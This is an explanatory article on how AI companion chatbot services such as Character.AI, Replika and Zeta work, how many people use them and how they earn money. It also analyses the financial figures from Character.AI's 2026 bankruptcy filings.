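# How AI companion products make money and what safety duties they owe their users

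## What is an AI companion product?

An AI companion product is a chatbot service that gives each user a lasting character to talk to, for company, romance or role-play. People return to the same character over weeks or months, and the company sells that continuing relationship. Replika and Character.AI are among the best known. The company that runs the service, its operator, usually lets people chat for free and seeks income from subscriptions, paid extras or advertising. Legislatures and courts have begun to impose duties on operators, above all to protect children and users in distress. Character Technologies, the operator of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company attributed the filing to its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a court application, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in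 Delaware* (2026).

AI companions are a type of conversational AI, meaning systems that people type or speak to in ordinary language. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) distinguishes them by the social companionship they offer, whether as a friend, mentor, relative or lover. A session with a general assistant such as ChatGPT can end once it has answered a question. Rijo wrote in *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026) that companions are designed with the aim that the conversation never quite ends. A customer-service bot handles an order or complaint, and the customer has no reason to return once the problem is resolved. Video game characters can have strong personalities, and some now talk freely, but their talk serves a game with its own rules and goals. California's law on companion chatbots excludes both customer-service bots and bots inside video games.

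Companion products are hardest to distinguish from general assistants. People confide in assistants too, and one respondent to a survey in Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counted ChatGPT as a friend and called it "Bestie". The two kinds of product also increasingly run on the same software. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) concludes that companions differ in their relational purpose and the settings that serve it. On that view, a companion product is one whose operator has built the service around a persistent character and a continuing relationship. Befriending ChatGPT does not make it a companion product, and Character.AI remains one even though its operator told the bankruptcy court that it runs an "entertainment platform".

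### How a companion works

The core of a companion is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. By itself, the model has no fixed identity and keeps no record of earlier conversations, so operators supply both. Rijo describes three layers around the model: a persona definition, a memory store and a set of human-like cues.

The persona is a written description of the character, which the operator's software sends to the model with the user's message. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) documented a complete example, a companion named Lita that they ran for about a month with nine colleagues at a Japanese technology company. Lita's persona text described a child of upper-primary-school age who spoke casually, kept to one or two sentences and avoided poetic language. A designer can let a persona shift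 with the conversation or hold it steady. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats this as a central design choice, since only a steady persona gives the user the same character each time.

Memory requires additional software because a language model works only from the text it is given. The software has to save facts from one session and add them to the text of a later one. Lita had four memory stores. The first held the last 20 turns of the conversation, and the second held up to 100 facts about each user. The third held observations about the user's habits, each with a confidence score. The fourth held up to 50 first-person notes about how Lita was supposedly changing. For each reply, the software passed the highest-scoring observations and notes to the model. The user sees only the character's replies, which might mention a job interview from the week before.

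Memory gives the user and the companion a "shared past", a term from *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companions. Memory let the teenagers recognise the companion as the same one from session to session, but it also meant that they were hurt when the companion forgot things.

But a companion's statements about its memory are poor evidence of what the software does. When Ikeda and Ishikawa checked Lita's records, they found that two of its memory stores had never combined new observations with old ones as designed, because the matching step split text at spaces, which written Japanese does not use. The nine users noticed little of this. They rated Lita's recall of earlier conversations above the middle of the scale and its understanding of their interests at the middle, although the store behind that understanding had discarded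 73.6% of its observations. The nine were colleagues of the researchers and do not represent users in general, but the case shows that a companion can claim to know someone when the mechanism behind the claim isn't working, and that the user has no way to check.

The third layer consists of features that make the output feel like a person's without improving the answer. According to Rijo's summary of court documents filed in Texas in December 2024, Character.AI used typing indicators, hesitations such as "um" and "uh", programmed pauses that imitate someone composing a message, and a voice with tone and inflection.

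Many companions also message users first. A chatbot normally replies only when a user writes to it, so sending an unprompted message requires a timer. Lita's software ran a check for each user every three minutes. It picked one of three starting points (the recent conversation, a stored memory or a "self thought") and had the model draft a message. A second call to the model then decided whether to send the draft, under the instruction "when in doubt, false", meaning the draft should not be sent. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) lists proactive contact among the basic elements of emotional companionship, along with persona and long-term memory. It adds that users need control over frequency, topics and quiet hours, or the messages become a "persistent disturbance".

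### Three kinds of product

Replika is the standard example of a product that gives the user a single long-term partner. The user sets up one character and keeps it, and *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* notes that the operator explicitly offers "friendship" or a "relationship" with it. Many products of this sort let the user choose the companion's background, personality, avatar and voice. The service's value to a user comes largely from the history built up with one character, which no rival app can supply.

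Character.AI is a library of characters that users write for other users to talk to. According to Rijo, it had more than eighteen million characters. A user may return to one character for months or try five in an evening. Talkie, CHAI and the South Korean app Zeta work in much the same way. The operator of such a library does not write most of the characters, but its model generates everything they say.

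A companion can also be a mode inside a general assistant. In July 2025, xAI added Ani, a flirtatious animated character, to its Grok assistant app. The working definition covers Ani but not the rest of Grok.

The number of companion apps depends on which ones are counted. Rijo cites the analytics firm Appfigures, which found 337 earning revenue in mid-2025, 128 of them new that year, and the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io, which has since examined 4,346.

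### From ELIZA to Character.AI

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA in January 1966. Its best-known script turned users' sentences back into questions, as a psychotherapist might, and people confided in it anyway, which alarmed Weizenbaum. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014 as an empathetic chatbot for social conversation and spun it out in 2020. The operator claims about 660 million users, an unaudited figure. Replika followed in 2017 from the company Luka, whose founder had trained a model on a dead friend's messages. Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public in 2022, with user-made characters as the product. In August 2024, Rijo records, Google paid roughly $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that also returned both founders to Google. Character.AI's bankruptcy came a little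 over two years later. On December 2, 2026, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the platform, which is to keep operating.

### How many people use companions

Published estimates of how many American adults use AI companions range from 3% to 35%, mostly because the surveys word the question differently. The narrowest estimate counts users of a named product. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 3% of US adults said they ever use Character.AI, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Among adults under 30, the Character.AI figure was 7%. These figures are minimums for the category because Pew's list of chatbots included no other dedicated companion. The list did include Grok, at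 8%, but that figure doesn't show how many people talk to Ani, Grok's companion character.

At the other end, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults in May 2026 whether they had ever used "AI companion apps" and let them interpret the term. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% said yes. Of all the adults surveyed, 10% had used such an app exactly once and 8% called themselves frequent users. Some respondents probably had ChatGPT or another assistant in mind.

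The Elon University center used a broad definition. It counted anyone who uses a language model such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude and had turned to one in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including romantic chat, company when lonely and amusement. By that definition, 27% of adult internet users in the United States were "AI companion users" in May 2026. Two thirds of them had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, 20% when they felt lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Only 8% had used Character.AI, while 83% had used ChatGPT. Eight per cent of 27% is about 2% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure, so the surveys hardly conflict. A few per cent of adults use Character.AI, the best-known companion library, and many more use a general assistant in ways that resemble companionship.

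Those broader users are more common among people under 50 and among men. The Elon center found them among 36% of internet users aged 18 to 29, 38% of those aged 30 to 49, and 17% and 14% of the two older groups. It also found them among 30% of men and 24% of women. Character.AI's users are younger, with most belonging to Generation Z or younger, and half are women, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*.

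Figures for teenagers vary even more. The most quoted, 72%, comes from a survey that the children's media group Common Sense Media ran in April and May 2025. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that the group defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which included ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika. Pew asked 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about named products that autumn and found that 9% used Character.AI and 59% used ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12% of the teenagers said they had got emotional support from a chatbot, and McClain, Anderson and colleagues, writing about the same survey, report that 16% had used one for casual conversation.

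Pew finished the interviews behind the 9% figure on October 9, 2025, before Character.AI restricted chat for minors. Later that month, the company announced that by November 25 it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, meaning chat in which users can type anything and the conversation has no set end (Fortune, 2025). Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters, but after that date they could chat freely only by getting past the age check.

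Newer surveys cover a wider range of people, but they again do not separate companion products from other AI. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) covers 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. It reports that nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 and 77% of teenagers had used a chatbot or companion, counting the two together. The widest study outside the United States is Gallup's online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third of them had used AI as a companion. That figure also covers AI of any kind, so it does not show how many people use companion apps.

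### The business terms

Operators usually state their size in monthly active users, the number of people who use a product at least once in a month. Character.AI had about 20 million. This measure counts a person who opens the app once the same as one who talks to a character every night, so operators also report engagement, meaning how often people use the product, for how long, and over how many weeks. Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, said its users averaged 80 minutes a day. The Decoder compared that with 70 minutes for Instagram and 84 for YouTube.

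The conversion rate, the share of users who pay, is below 5% across companion products, according to Deepsee.io research that Rijo cites. At that rate, a service with 20 million monthly users would have fewer than a million paying customers.

Those free conversations still cost the operator money. Compute cost is what the operator pays for the processors that train its models and generate every reply. A social network can show one video to a million people, but a companion product has to generate new text for each user. Before each reply, the model must process the persona, the retrieved memories and the recent conversation. If the same model serves free and paying users, an hour of chat therefore costs the operator roughly the same for both.

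## How do companion apps earn money?

Companion apps, like other consumer AI products, earn most of their money from the few users who pay. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a ranking for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that essentially all AI revenue has come from subscriptions or usage charges, whereas earlier consumer technology relied on advertising and transaction fees. Companion operators have added other methods, such as virtual gems and paid romance. Subscriptions bring in more when users stay subscribed longer, virtual currencies when they send more messages, and advertising when they spend more time in the app.

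### Subscriptions

Subscribers usually pay for faster replies, a longer memory or a stronger model in a chat that is otherwise free. Character.AI+, the paid tier of Character.AI, costs $9.99 a month, according to Rijo. Fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe, so that price would bring in at most about 50 cents a month per active user before the app store's commission. Character.AI made less than that, roughly 26 cents a month for each of about 20 million users, based on monthly revenue of more than $5.3 million reported in PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

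A subscriber pays a fixed monthly price, but each reply adds to the operator's costs. If the subscription is *p* a month, each reply costs the operator *c*, and the character sends *m* replies a month, the operator keeps *p* − *cm*. If a reply costs a tenth of a cent, a $9.99 subscription covers about 10,000 replies a month, or 330 a day, and the operator loses money on anyone who receives more.

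The most profitable subscriber would renew for years and write little, but someone who hardly opens the app will probably cancel, so the operator still needs users to be attached enough to renew. An annual plan makes revenue depend less on use, because the operator collects the money before it knows how much the user will write.

### In-app currency

Some companion apps sell packs of tokens, gems or coins, which users spend in small amounts on messages, generated images, gifts for the character or extra features. Replika, for example, has sold gems that users exchange for clothes and personality traits for their companion.

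When the in-app currency buys messages, the operator earns (*q* − *c*)*m* from a user who sends *m* messages. Each message adds to profit as long as its price, *q*, is higher than its cost to the operator, *c*, so heavy users, who reduce profit under a flat subscription, become the most profitable. Suppose 500 gems cost $5 and each message uses two. A message then costs two cents, and someone who sends 100 a day spends $60 a month, six times the price of Character.AI+. The app shows the price in gems, so users have to work out the dollar amount themselves.

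Mobile games with similar currencies often depend on a small number of very heavy spenders. It is less clear whether companion apps do. Moore found that the top 10% of spenders account for roughly half of all observed spending on consumer AI, but they disproportionately buy coding, productivity and creative tools.

### Paid romance and sex

Some operators let users chat with a companion as a friend for free but charge for a romantic or sexual relationship. Paying may change the character's status to romantic partner, relax a content filter, or unlock explicit images and voice messages. In early 2023, Replika included romantic and erotic role-play in its Pro subscription, which cost $69.99 a year. With this pricing, the operator earns more when the relationship becomes more intense, even if the user doesn't send more messages.

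Rijo puts the revenue of 214 romantic and adult companion apps at $162.8 million for the first half of 2026. The average is about $760,000 per app, but a typical app probably earned far less. Appfigures found in 2025 that the top 10% of companion apps took 89% of the category's revenue, as reported in BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track*. If revenue was split the same way among the romantic and adult apps, about 21 of them shared $145 million and the rest averaged less than $100,000 each.

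Starting with its October 2026 edition, the Andreessen Horowitz industry ranking excludes products designed primarily for sexual use. Moore says the firm now treats them as a separate category and that the change does not mean demand has fallen.

### Bundles and licences

xAI sells its companions as part of a larger subscription. When the company introduced Ani, access came with SuperGrok, a $30-a-month plan for Grok. The buyer gets the assistant and the character together, so extra messages to Ani bring in nothing extra. The companion pays for itself only if it persuades people to subscribe or stops them from leaving.

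That makes Ani's contribution hard to isolate. *State of AI Apps 2026* (Ma, 2026), a report for the analytics firm Sensor Tower, describes "explosive revenue growth" on mobile for Claude and Gemini as well as Grok, so Grok's growth may owe little to companions. A bundle does have one clear advantage, because the operator can offer the companion to people who already pay, while a separate companion app has to persuade each user to take out a new subscription.

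An operator can earn money from a character's fame by licensing a popular character to a publisher or game studio, or by paying a rights holder for permission to offer a famous one. To license a character to others, the operator must own one that other companies want. This is difficult when users write the characters and often borrow them from films and television. In September 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI remove chatbots based on Disney's characters.

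Zeta, run by the South Korean company Scatter Lab, is now aiming at the market for webtoons, comics made for reading on phones, according to Edaily's *한 달 40시간 푹 빠졌다”… 챗GPT 누르고 네이버웹툰 턱밑까지 온 ‘제타’* (2026). Webtoon publishers routinely sell the television rights to their stories. To do the same, Zeta would first need characters that people want to follow outside a chat.

### Advertising

Advertising can earn money from the more than 95% of users who do not subscribe. Dootchi, a Chinese-made companion app for overseas users, funds its free version with advertisements and sells a better version through several subscription tiers. *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a market analysis on a Chinese commercial news page, reports that Dootchi passed four million downloads within three months of its launch and describes lightly restricted conversation as one of the app's main attractions.

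Advertising income has to cover the compute cost of free users' replies. If each reply brings in *a* from advertising and costs *c* in compute, the operator earns (*a* − *c*)*m* on *m* replies. More time in the app increases earnings only when *a* is larger than *c*. If advertising rates are too low to cover the compute cost, the operator loses more money as free users chat more.

Most advertising in apps appears around the content, in a banner or a video between screens. Several companies now sell places inside the conversation itself. Rijo lists three steps in the growth of that business:

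- In April 2025, Kontext raised $10 million to place advertisements in generative AI apps according to the context.
- In December 2025, the advertising technology company PubMatic opened Kontext's places to automated buying.
- In June 2026, Taboola extended its own system to chatbots built by other developers.

Advertising inside chat interfaces remains a small market compared with other advertising around AI. The research firm EMARKETER expects it to make up less than a fifth of US AI advertising in 2026, with more than 80% running next to AI content. These figures are not specific to companion products.

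Companion apps also pose a problem for advertisers, who often cannot tell what they are buying. Automated systems sort apps partly by age rating and bundle identifier (the technical name under which an app is registered), both of which developers declare themselves. Deepsee.io found that 60% of the 4,346 companion apps it examined had ratings that made them accessible to minors. On Apple's store, 1,058 listings had the 4+ rating, which is meant for apps with no objectionable material. One "girlfriend" app had the identifier of a QR-code scanner. A brand that wants to avoid sexual chatbots could therefore end up advertising in one, and Deepsee.io treats the whole category as high risk.

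The two big app stores give many companion apps different age ratings. Of 306 companion apps available on both, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ on the App Store.

Meta can earn advertising money from chats without putting advertisements in them. The company announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might later see an advertisement for boots. Meta said it would not target advertisements using conversations about sensitive subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. The policy covers a general assistant as well as companion-like characters, but the method would suit a companion product especially well because its users talk at length about themselves. Under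 this model, even a short conversation is worth more to the operator when the user reveals more.

### What individual companies earn

CHAI shows how much revenue a very small company can make from AI companions. In a July 2026 press release, the company reported more than $100 million a year in revenue and a team of around 15, or over $6 million per employee (Chai, 2026). The headline gives the revenue as annual recurring revenue (ARR). Companies commonly calculate ARR by multiplying a recent month's subscription income by twelve, so it may differ from what they earned over the past year.

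The release contains no profit figure. CHAI has so few employees that it probably spends far more on computing than on offices or administration. Its investors include CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and AMD Ventures, the investment arm of a chipmaker, according to an October release (Chai, 2026).

Zeta offers better evidence that a companion product can make a profit. Scatter Lab opened it to the public in April 2024 and became profitable seven months later, according to Financial News' *Scatter Lab, Achieves Profit for 3 Consecutive Quarters* (2025). By July 2025, the company had quarterly sales of about 5.2 billion won and an operating margin of 17%, which implies an operating profit of roughly 0.9 billion won. Scatter Lab reported revenue of 70.9 billion won, or roughly $50 million, for the first half of 2026 and says it remained profitable. That revenue averages more than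 35 billion won a quarter, nearly seven times the level of a year earlier.

Zeta achieved this without limiting how much people chat. Edaily's headline puts use at 40 hours a month, or 80 minutes a day, the same average that Character.AI's chief executive gave for its users. A companion product can be profitable even with long conversations if its revenue per hour exceeds its compute cost per hour, and Scatter Lab's figures suggest that Zeta's does.

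Zeta's growth also required marketing. According to Sensor Tower figures reported by DigitalToday, Zeta had the largest share of TikTok advertising exposure among generative AI apps in the first quarter of 2026. By March it was adding about 400,000 downloads a month, and Japan had overtaken South Korea as its largest source of downloads.

Talkie, from the Chinese company MiniMax, has a larger audience than Character.AI. It had more than 30 million monthly active users in July 2026, according to *7月海外AI应用市场分析*. MiniMax earns money from Talkie through advertising and payments from users.

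### How large is the market?

Estimates of the market's size depend on which apps analysts include and which payments they can see, so the main published totals are not directly comparable.

| Source | What the total covers | Period | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appfigures, in Rijo | Companion apps on Apple's and Google's stores | First half of 2025 | $82 million |
| Ma, for Sensor Tower | Mobile revenue of AI companion apps | First quarter of 2026 | $150 million |
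| Rijo | 214 romantic and adult companion apps | First half of 2026 | $162.8 million |

Sensor Tower's first-quarter revenue figure for companion apps is almost as large as the six-month total for romantic and adult apps, $162.8 million. If revenue had held steady in the second quarter, Sensor Tower's category would have reached about $300 million for the half-year. The $162.8 million can't be added to that, because many of the same apps may appear in both totals. The figures also don't show that romantic and adult apps make up half the market, since the two lists of apps may differ.

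Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. According to BusinessGhana, Appfigures counts apps in which people interact with ready-made or user-made characters "meant to embody an actual personality". An analyst who starts from romantic and adult apps will leave out many characters that people use for adventure stories or friendship. Totals even a few months apart can also differ considerably because the market is growing. DigitalToday reports that companion apps' in-app revenue rose by about 30% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

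The companies' own figures can be used as a rough check on Sensor Tower's $150 million. CHAI's stated revenue is about $25 million a quarter, and the first-half revenue of Scatter Lab, which makes Zeta, works out to a similar amount per quarter. If all that money came through the app stores, the two companies would account for about a third of Sensor Tower's total. That is plausible, since Sensor Tower ranks PolyBuzz and CHAI as the two largest companion apps by revenue and Zeta third.

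Estimates of in-app purchases miss any subscriptions that operators sell on their own websites. These missed sales may be growing. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of people who used Zeta only on the web rose 87% from a year earlier, and the number who used both the web and the app rose 157%, though these figures count users rather than payments.

Card data can capture some of these web sales. Moore's ranking includes US consumer card spending tracked by the data firm YipitData, and this data included dozens of sellers missing from the web and mobile traffic lists. But the card data covers only the United States, and the ranking leaves out products designed for sexual use, so the ranking doesn't cover the whole market either.

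The totals also don't show whether each user is spending more. Ma reports that companion revenue is growing significantly faster than the number of users, which suggests that a larger share of users pay or that paying users spend more. Appfigures' numbers for 2025 seem to conflict. Rijo cites a rise in revenue per download from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18 in 2025. But according to BusinessGhana, downloads in the first half of 2025 rose by 88% from a year earlier and revenue by only 64%, which would mean a fall of about 13% in revenue per download. The two comparisons must use different periods or methods, so the apparent doubling is weak evidence that users are spending more.

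Companion apps earn a small share of consumer AI revenue, whichever estimate is most accurate. Sensor Tower's estimate of $150 million was about 8% of the $1.9 billion that generative AI apps earned on mobile in that quarter. ChatGPT alone earned nearly $1.3 billion.

### The power of app stores and payment firms

Apple and Google decide whether a companion app can reach most phones, and they take a share of what it sells there. Apple's standard commission is 30%, although smaller developers can pay 15%. At the standard rate, a $9.99 subscription leaves the operator with about $6.99 before computing costs. The operator therefore has good reason to send customers to its website to subscribe.

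Apple used to forbid most apps from linking to outside payment, but a US court ruling required it to allow such links. It still polices how apps charge. In April 2026, Apple removed Cal AI, a calorie tracker, and restored it after the developer fixed the problems. Apple objected to how the app presented its prices, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulled Cal AI for Deceptive Billing Design, Not External Payments* (2026). Companion apps that sell subscriptions through Apple's store face the same rules.

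Apple can also demand changes to what an AI product generates. In January 2026, it privately threatened to remove Grok from the App Store after people used the app to make sexualised deepfakes of real people. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple rejected xAI's first fix and accepted the second. The dispute was about image generation, but removal would also have prevented new iPhone customers from getting Ani, the companion in the same app. A disadvantage of bundling is that a problem with one feature can endanger sales of all the others.

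CHAI has a history of trouble with the app stores. PiunikaWeb's *Chai AI no longer available on Android and iOS* describes an earlier period when the app disappeared from both Apple's and Google's. People could not install it on a new phone, and existing users could not update it. In July 2026, CHAI announced that it was in Apple's review process again. The team had added "an entirely new AI governance system", and the founder, William Beauchamp, called the new version the safest the company had released.

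The announcement does not include the reason for the review or Apple's decision. The timing suggests that CHAI sped up its safety work because it needed Apple's approval, although the company describes the work as part of a regular cycle of testing and repair. CHAI was still recruiting engineers in October, so the review had evidently not put it out of business.

Chen reports in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* that Talkie disappeared from Apple's US store but remained available on Google Play. Its maker gave little explanation beyond "technical reasons". An app that loses one store can still earn money from the other, from its website and from existing subscribers, but it loses a main source of new customers.

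An operator that sells on the web avoids the app stores' content rules but still has to take payment. Most customers pay by card, through a processor that has to follow the rules of networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Those rules put extra conditions on sexual content, and some processors refuse to handle it at all. In July 2025, Valve removed a number of sexual games from Steam, its online store, citing the standards of its payment processors and the card networks. An adult companion app that lost its processor would be unable to renew subscriptions or sell tokens until it found another, even if its website stayed online.

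## Why did Character.AI lose money with 20 million monthly users?

Character.AI earned less from its average user than it spent on computing for that user, and it also had staff, legal and marketing costs. By August 2026 it was selling subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases but was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The figure of 20 million monthly users is in doubt, because the company told the bankruptcy court it had about 12 million.

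The figure of 20 million monthly users and most of the others here come from a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, Character.AI's chief executive. He signed it on October 13, 2026, a day after the company filed for Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a business keep running under court supervision. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest account of the declaration. Adams, who became chief executive after his predecessor left, also works for Areté Partners, the company's proposed financial adviser. The declaration supported the company's request for a quick sale, so the company had a reason to stress that it could not carry on alone. But the figures are sworn, and they are far more detailed than anything the company's private rivals have published.

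### What the company earned and spent

Compute was the largest expense. According to Bot Mutiny, it averaged $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it totaled $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. The 2024 total, roughly $166 million, was more than the $150 million the company raised in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Salaries and benefits cost another $19.7 million from January to August 2026, or about $2.5 million a month.

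Revenue started very low and grew quickly. Subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025, its first full month, to $2.5 million in August 2026. The two August figures add up to the company's total revenue for that month, $5.3 million, so in-app purchases, introduced in early 2026, either earned almost nothing or are included in the subscription figure.

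Press reports give $2.8 million as both total revenue for December 2025 (Landymore, 2026, *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened*) and subscription revenue for August 2026 (Rijo). Both can be right, in which case total revenue nearly doubled in eight months.

The company spent $13.3 million to $14.3 million in August, based on its operating loss of $8 million to $9 million and revenue of $5.3 million. Compute and salaries, at their average for the year, account for about $9.5 million of that. The other $3.8 million to $4.8 million must have gone to other expenses, including lawyers and marketing. Rijo puts compute at 45% of costs. If that share applies to the first eight months of 2026, total spending averaged about $15.6 million a month, so August spending was below average. That is consistent with the company's description of its August loss as an improvement.

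### Revenue and cost per user

The per-user figures depend heavily on which user count is correct. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news analysis of the bankruptcy, gives more than 20 million monthly users. Webrazzi's *İflas eden Character.AI, 21 milyon kullanıcının verilerini 10 milyon dolara satabilir* (2026), which covers the proposed sale of user data, refers to 21 million users. Adams gave about 12 million monthly users but also wrote of "tens of millions of users", and another court filing lists about 163 million current and past users. The larger numbers may include people who no longer use the app. The 12 million figure is better for calculating per-user results because it is sworn and explicitly monthly, but the table shows the result for each count.

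| Monthly item | Total | Per user, if 20 million | Per user, if 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, August 2026 | $5.3 million | 26.5 cents | 44 cents |
| Compute, average for January to August | $7.0 million | 35 cents | 58 cents |
| Salaries and benefits, same average | $2.5 million | 12 cents | 21 cents |
| Other costs, August (the remainder) | $3.8–4.8 million | 19–24 cents | 32–40 cents |
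| Operating loss, August | $8–9 million | 40–45 cents | 67–75 cents |

Revenue covered about three quarters of compute costs with either user count, because changing the count scales every amount by the same factor.

The totals also show that compute was only part of the problem, and that saving on any one item would not have been enough to break even. With free processors, the company would still have lost $1 million to $2 million in August. If it had paid only for compute and salaries, with no lawyers, marketing or other expenses, it would have lost about $4 million.

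### How many subscribers would have been enough?

Monthly subscription revenue of $2.8 million implies about 280,000 subscribers at $9.99 each, or 1.4% of 20 million users and 2.3% of 12 million. The true number could be higher because some people may pay less through annual plans or foreign prices. If the $2.8 million is what remained after a 30% app-store commission on every sale, it implies about 400,000 subscribers.

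Some press reports give a much lower subscriber count. 杨 reports about 139,000 subscribers at the time of the bankruptcy, a conversion rate below 0.7%. That count is almost certainly out of date, because Rijo reported the same number in December 2024. It fits that date well, since 139,000 people paying $9.99 would bring in about $1.4 million a month, between the $0.6 million of January 2024 and the later peak. To account for revenue in August 2026, each would have had to pay about $20, twice the price of the plan. 杨 also reports operating costs of $30 million a month, more than double what the August loss and revenue imply.

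To cover its August costs without more advertising, the company needed $10.8 million to $11.8 million from subscriptions. That would take 1.1 million to 1.2 million subscribers paying full price, around four times as many as it had. They would make up 5% to 6% of 20 million users, slightly above the usual conversion rate of less than 5% for companion products, or 9% to 10% of 12 million users. If the company paid a 30% commission on every subscription, it would need about 8% of the larger user base or 13% to 14% of the smaller one to subscribe.

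Advertising could have closed the gap instead, but only by growing more than fourfold again, to at least $10.5 million a month.

### What the company tried

The company saved the most by changing how it built and ran its models. Adams wrote that it began generating replies on cheaper processors. It also stopped developing its own foundation models, the large general models that companies train from scratch. Instead it adapted open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to use. Adapting an existing model avoids most of the expense of training.

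Average monthly compute costs fell by half between 2024 and 2026. It is unclear how much of the drop came from better engineering, because 杨 notes that computing power also became much cheaper. The number of users may have fallen too. If Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in 2024 and 12 million in 2026, monthly compute costs per user fell from 69 cents to 58 cents, a much smaller drop than in the total.

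The company also cut staff, and other employees quit because they "began questioning Character's long-term viability", according to court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny. According to 杨, the team shrank from more than 80 people to just over 20 shortly before the bankruptcy, when about 65 moved to Disney. Job cuts could save only so much, because the entire wage bill was less than a third of the August loss.

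Character.AI launched advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and renegotiated its revenue share with a large advertising provider in March 2026. Landymore reports that the company also tightened usage limits and moved people to cheaper models, and that these changes and the advertisements made the product worse for users. Saving money this way is awkward because the people the company needs to persuade to pay are the ones who notice when a character gets duller. Subscription revenue still peaked after most of these changes, so they did not drive away enough paying customers to show in the total.

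### Was free chat the main cause?

Character.AI's free service offered nearly everything that people came for, including hours of chat with a character for anyone willing to wait. Subscribers to Character.AI+ mostly paid to get the same chat faster. In a court petition over characters that posed as health professionals, the Pennsylvania Department of State says the subscription offered priority access, shorter delays and no waiting rooms.

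Adams put average use at about 120 minutes a day, up from the 80 minutes given by the previous chief executive. If 12 million people chatted for two hours every day, they would total 720 million hours a month. Each hour would then have cost about one cent in compute and earned about a third of a cent from advertising. But the average probably covers only days on which people opened the app. If so, the total was lower and each hour cost more.

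Advertising covered about 36% of the average compute bill, however many hours users chatted. It could have paid for free users' replies only if subscribers and model training accounted for the other 64%. That is unlikely because only about 2% of users subscribed, even if they chatted far more than everyone else. So a typical free user probably cost the company more in compute than they brought in, and longer conversations increased the loss.

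The explanation that best fits the accounts is that Character.AI spent far more on compute than it earned from subscriptions. In January 2024, subscriptions earned $0.6 million, while compute cost an average of $13.8 million a month that year. The timing also fits, since the company had this problem before its founders left and before the first big lawsuit.

### Did the Google deal ruin the company?

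A 2024 licensing deal took Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, back to Google. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) describes the deal as an unusual way of acquiring a company. Dozens of other employees left with the founders, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Character.AI kept its app and users, and still had to pay to serve them.

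After the founders left under the deal, subscription revenue kept growing and compute costs fell. The argument against the deal is that it removed the people best able to make the models cheaper or better. The company later stopped building its own foundation models, which had been the founders' speciality.

At a loss of $9 million a month, Google's $2.7 billion payment would have lasted 25 years. But Character.AI filed for bankruptcy about two years after the deal with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Most of the payment therefore can't have stayed in the business, and presumably went to shareholders, much as it would have in an ordinary purchase. The deal didn't cause the losses, but it rewarded the people who had funded them and left a weaker company to find new funding.

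### Lawsuits, Disney and teenagers

Character.AI has given its legal troubles different weight in public and in court. Its public announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", in that order. In court, Adams put more emphasis on the cost of the technology and wrote that "at all times, Character has struggled with profitability". Koebler reports that the filings cite legal costs as one cause but describe a business that was unsustainable even without them. Compute and salaries alone exceeded revenue by about $4 million a month, which supports that description.

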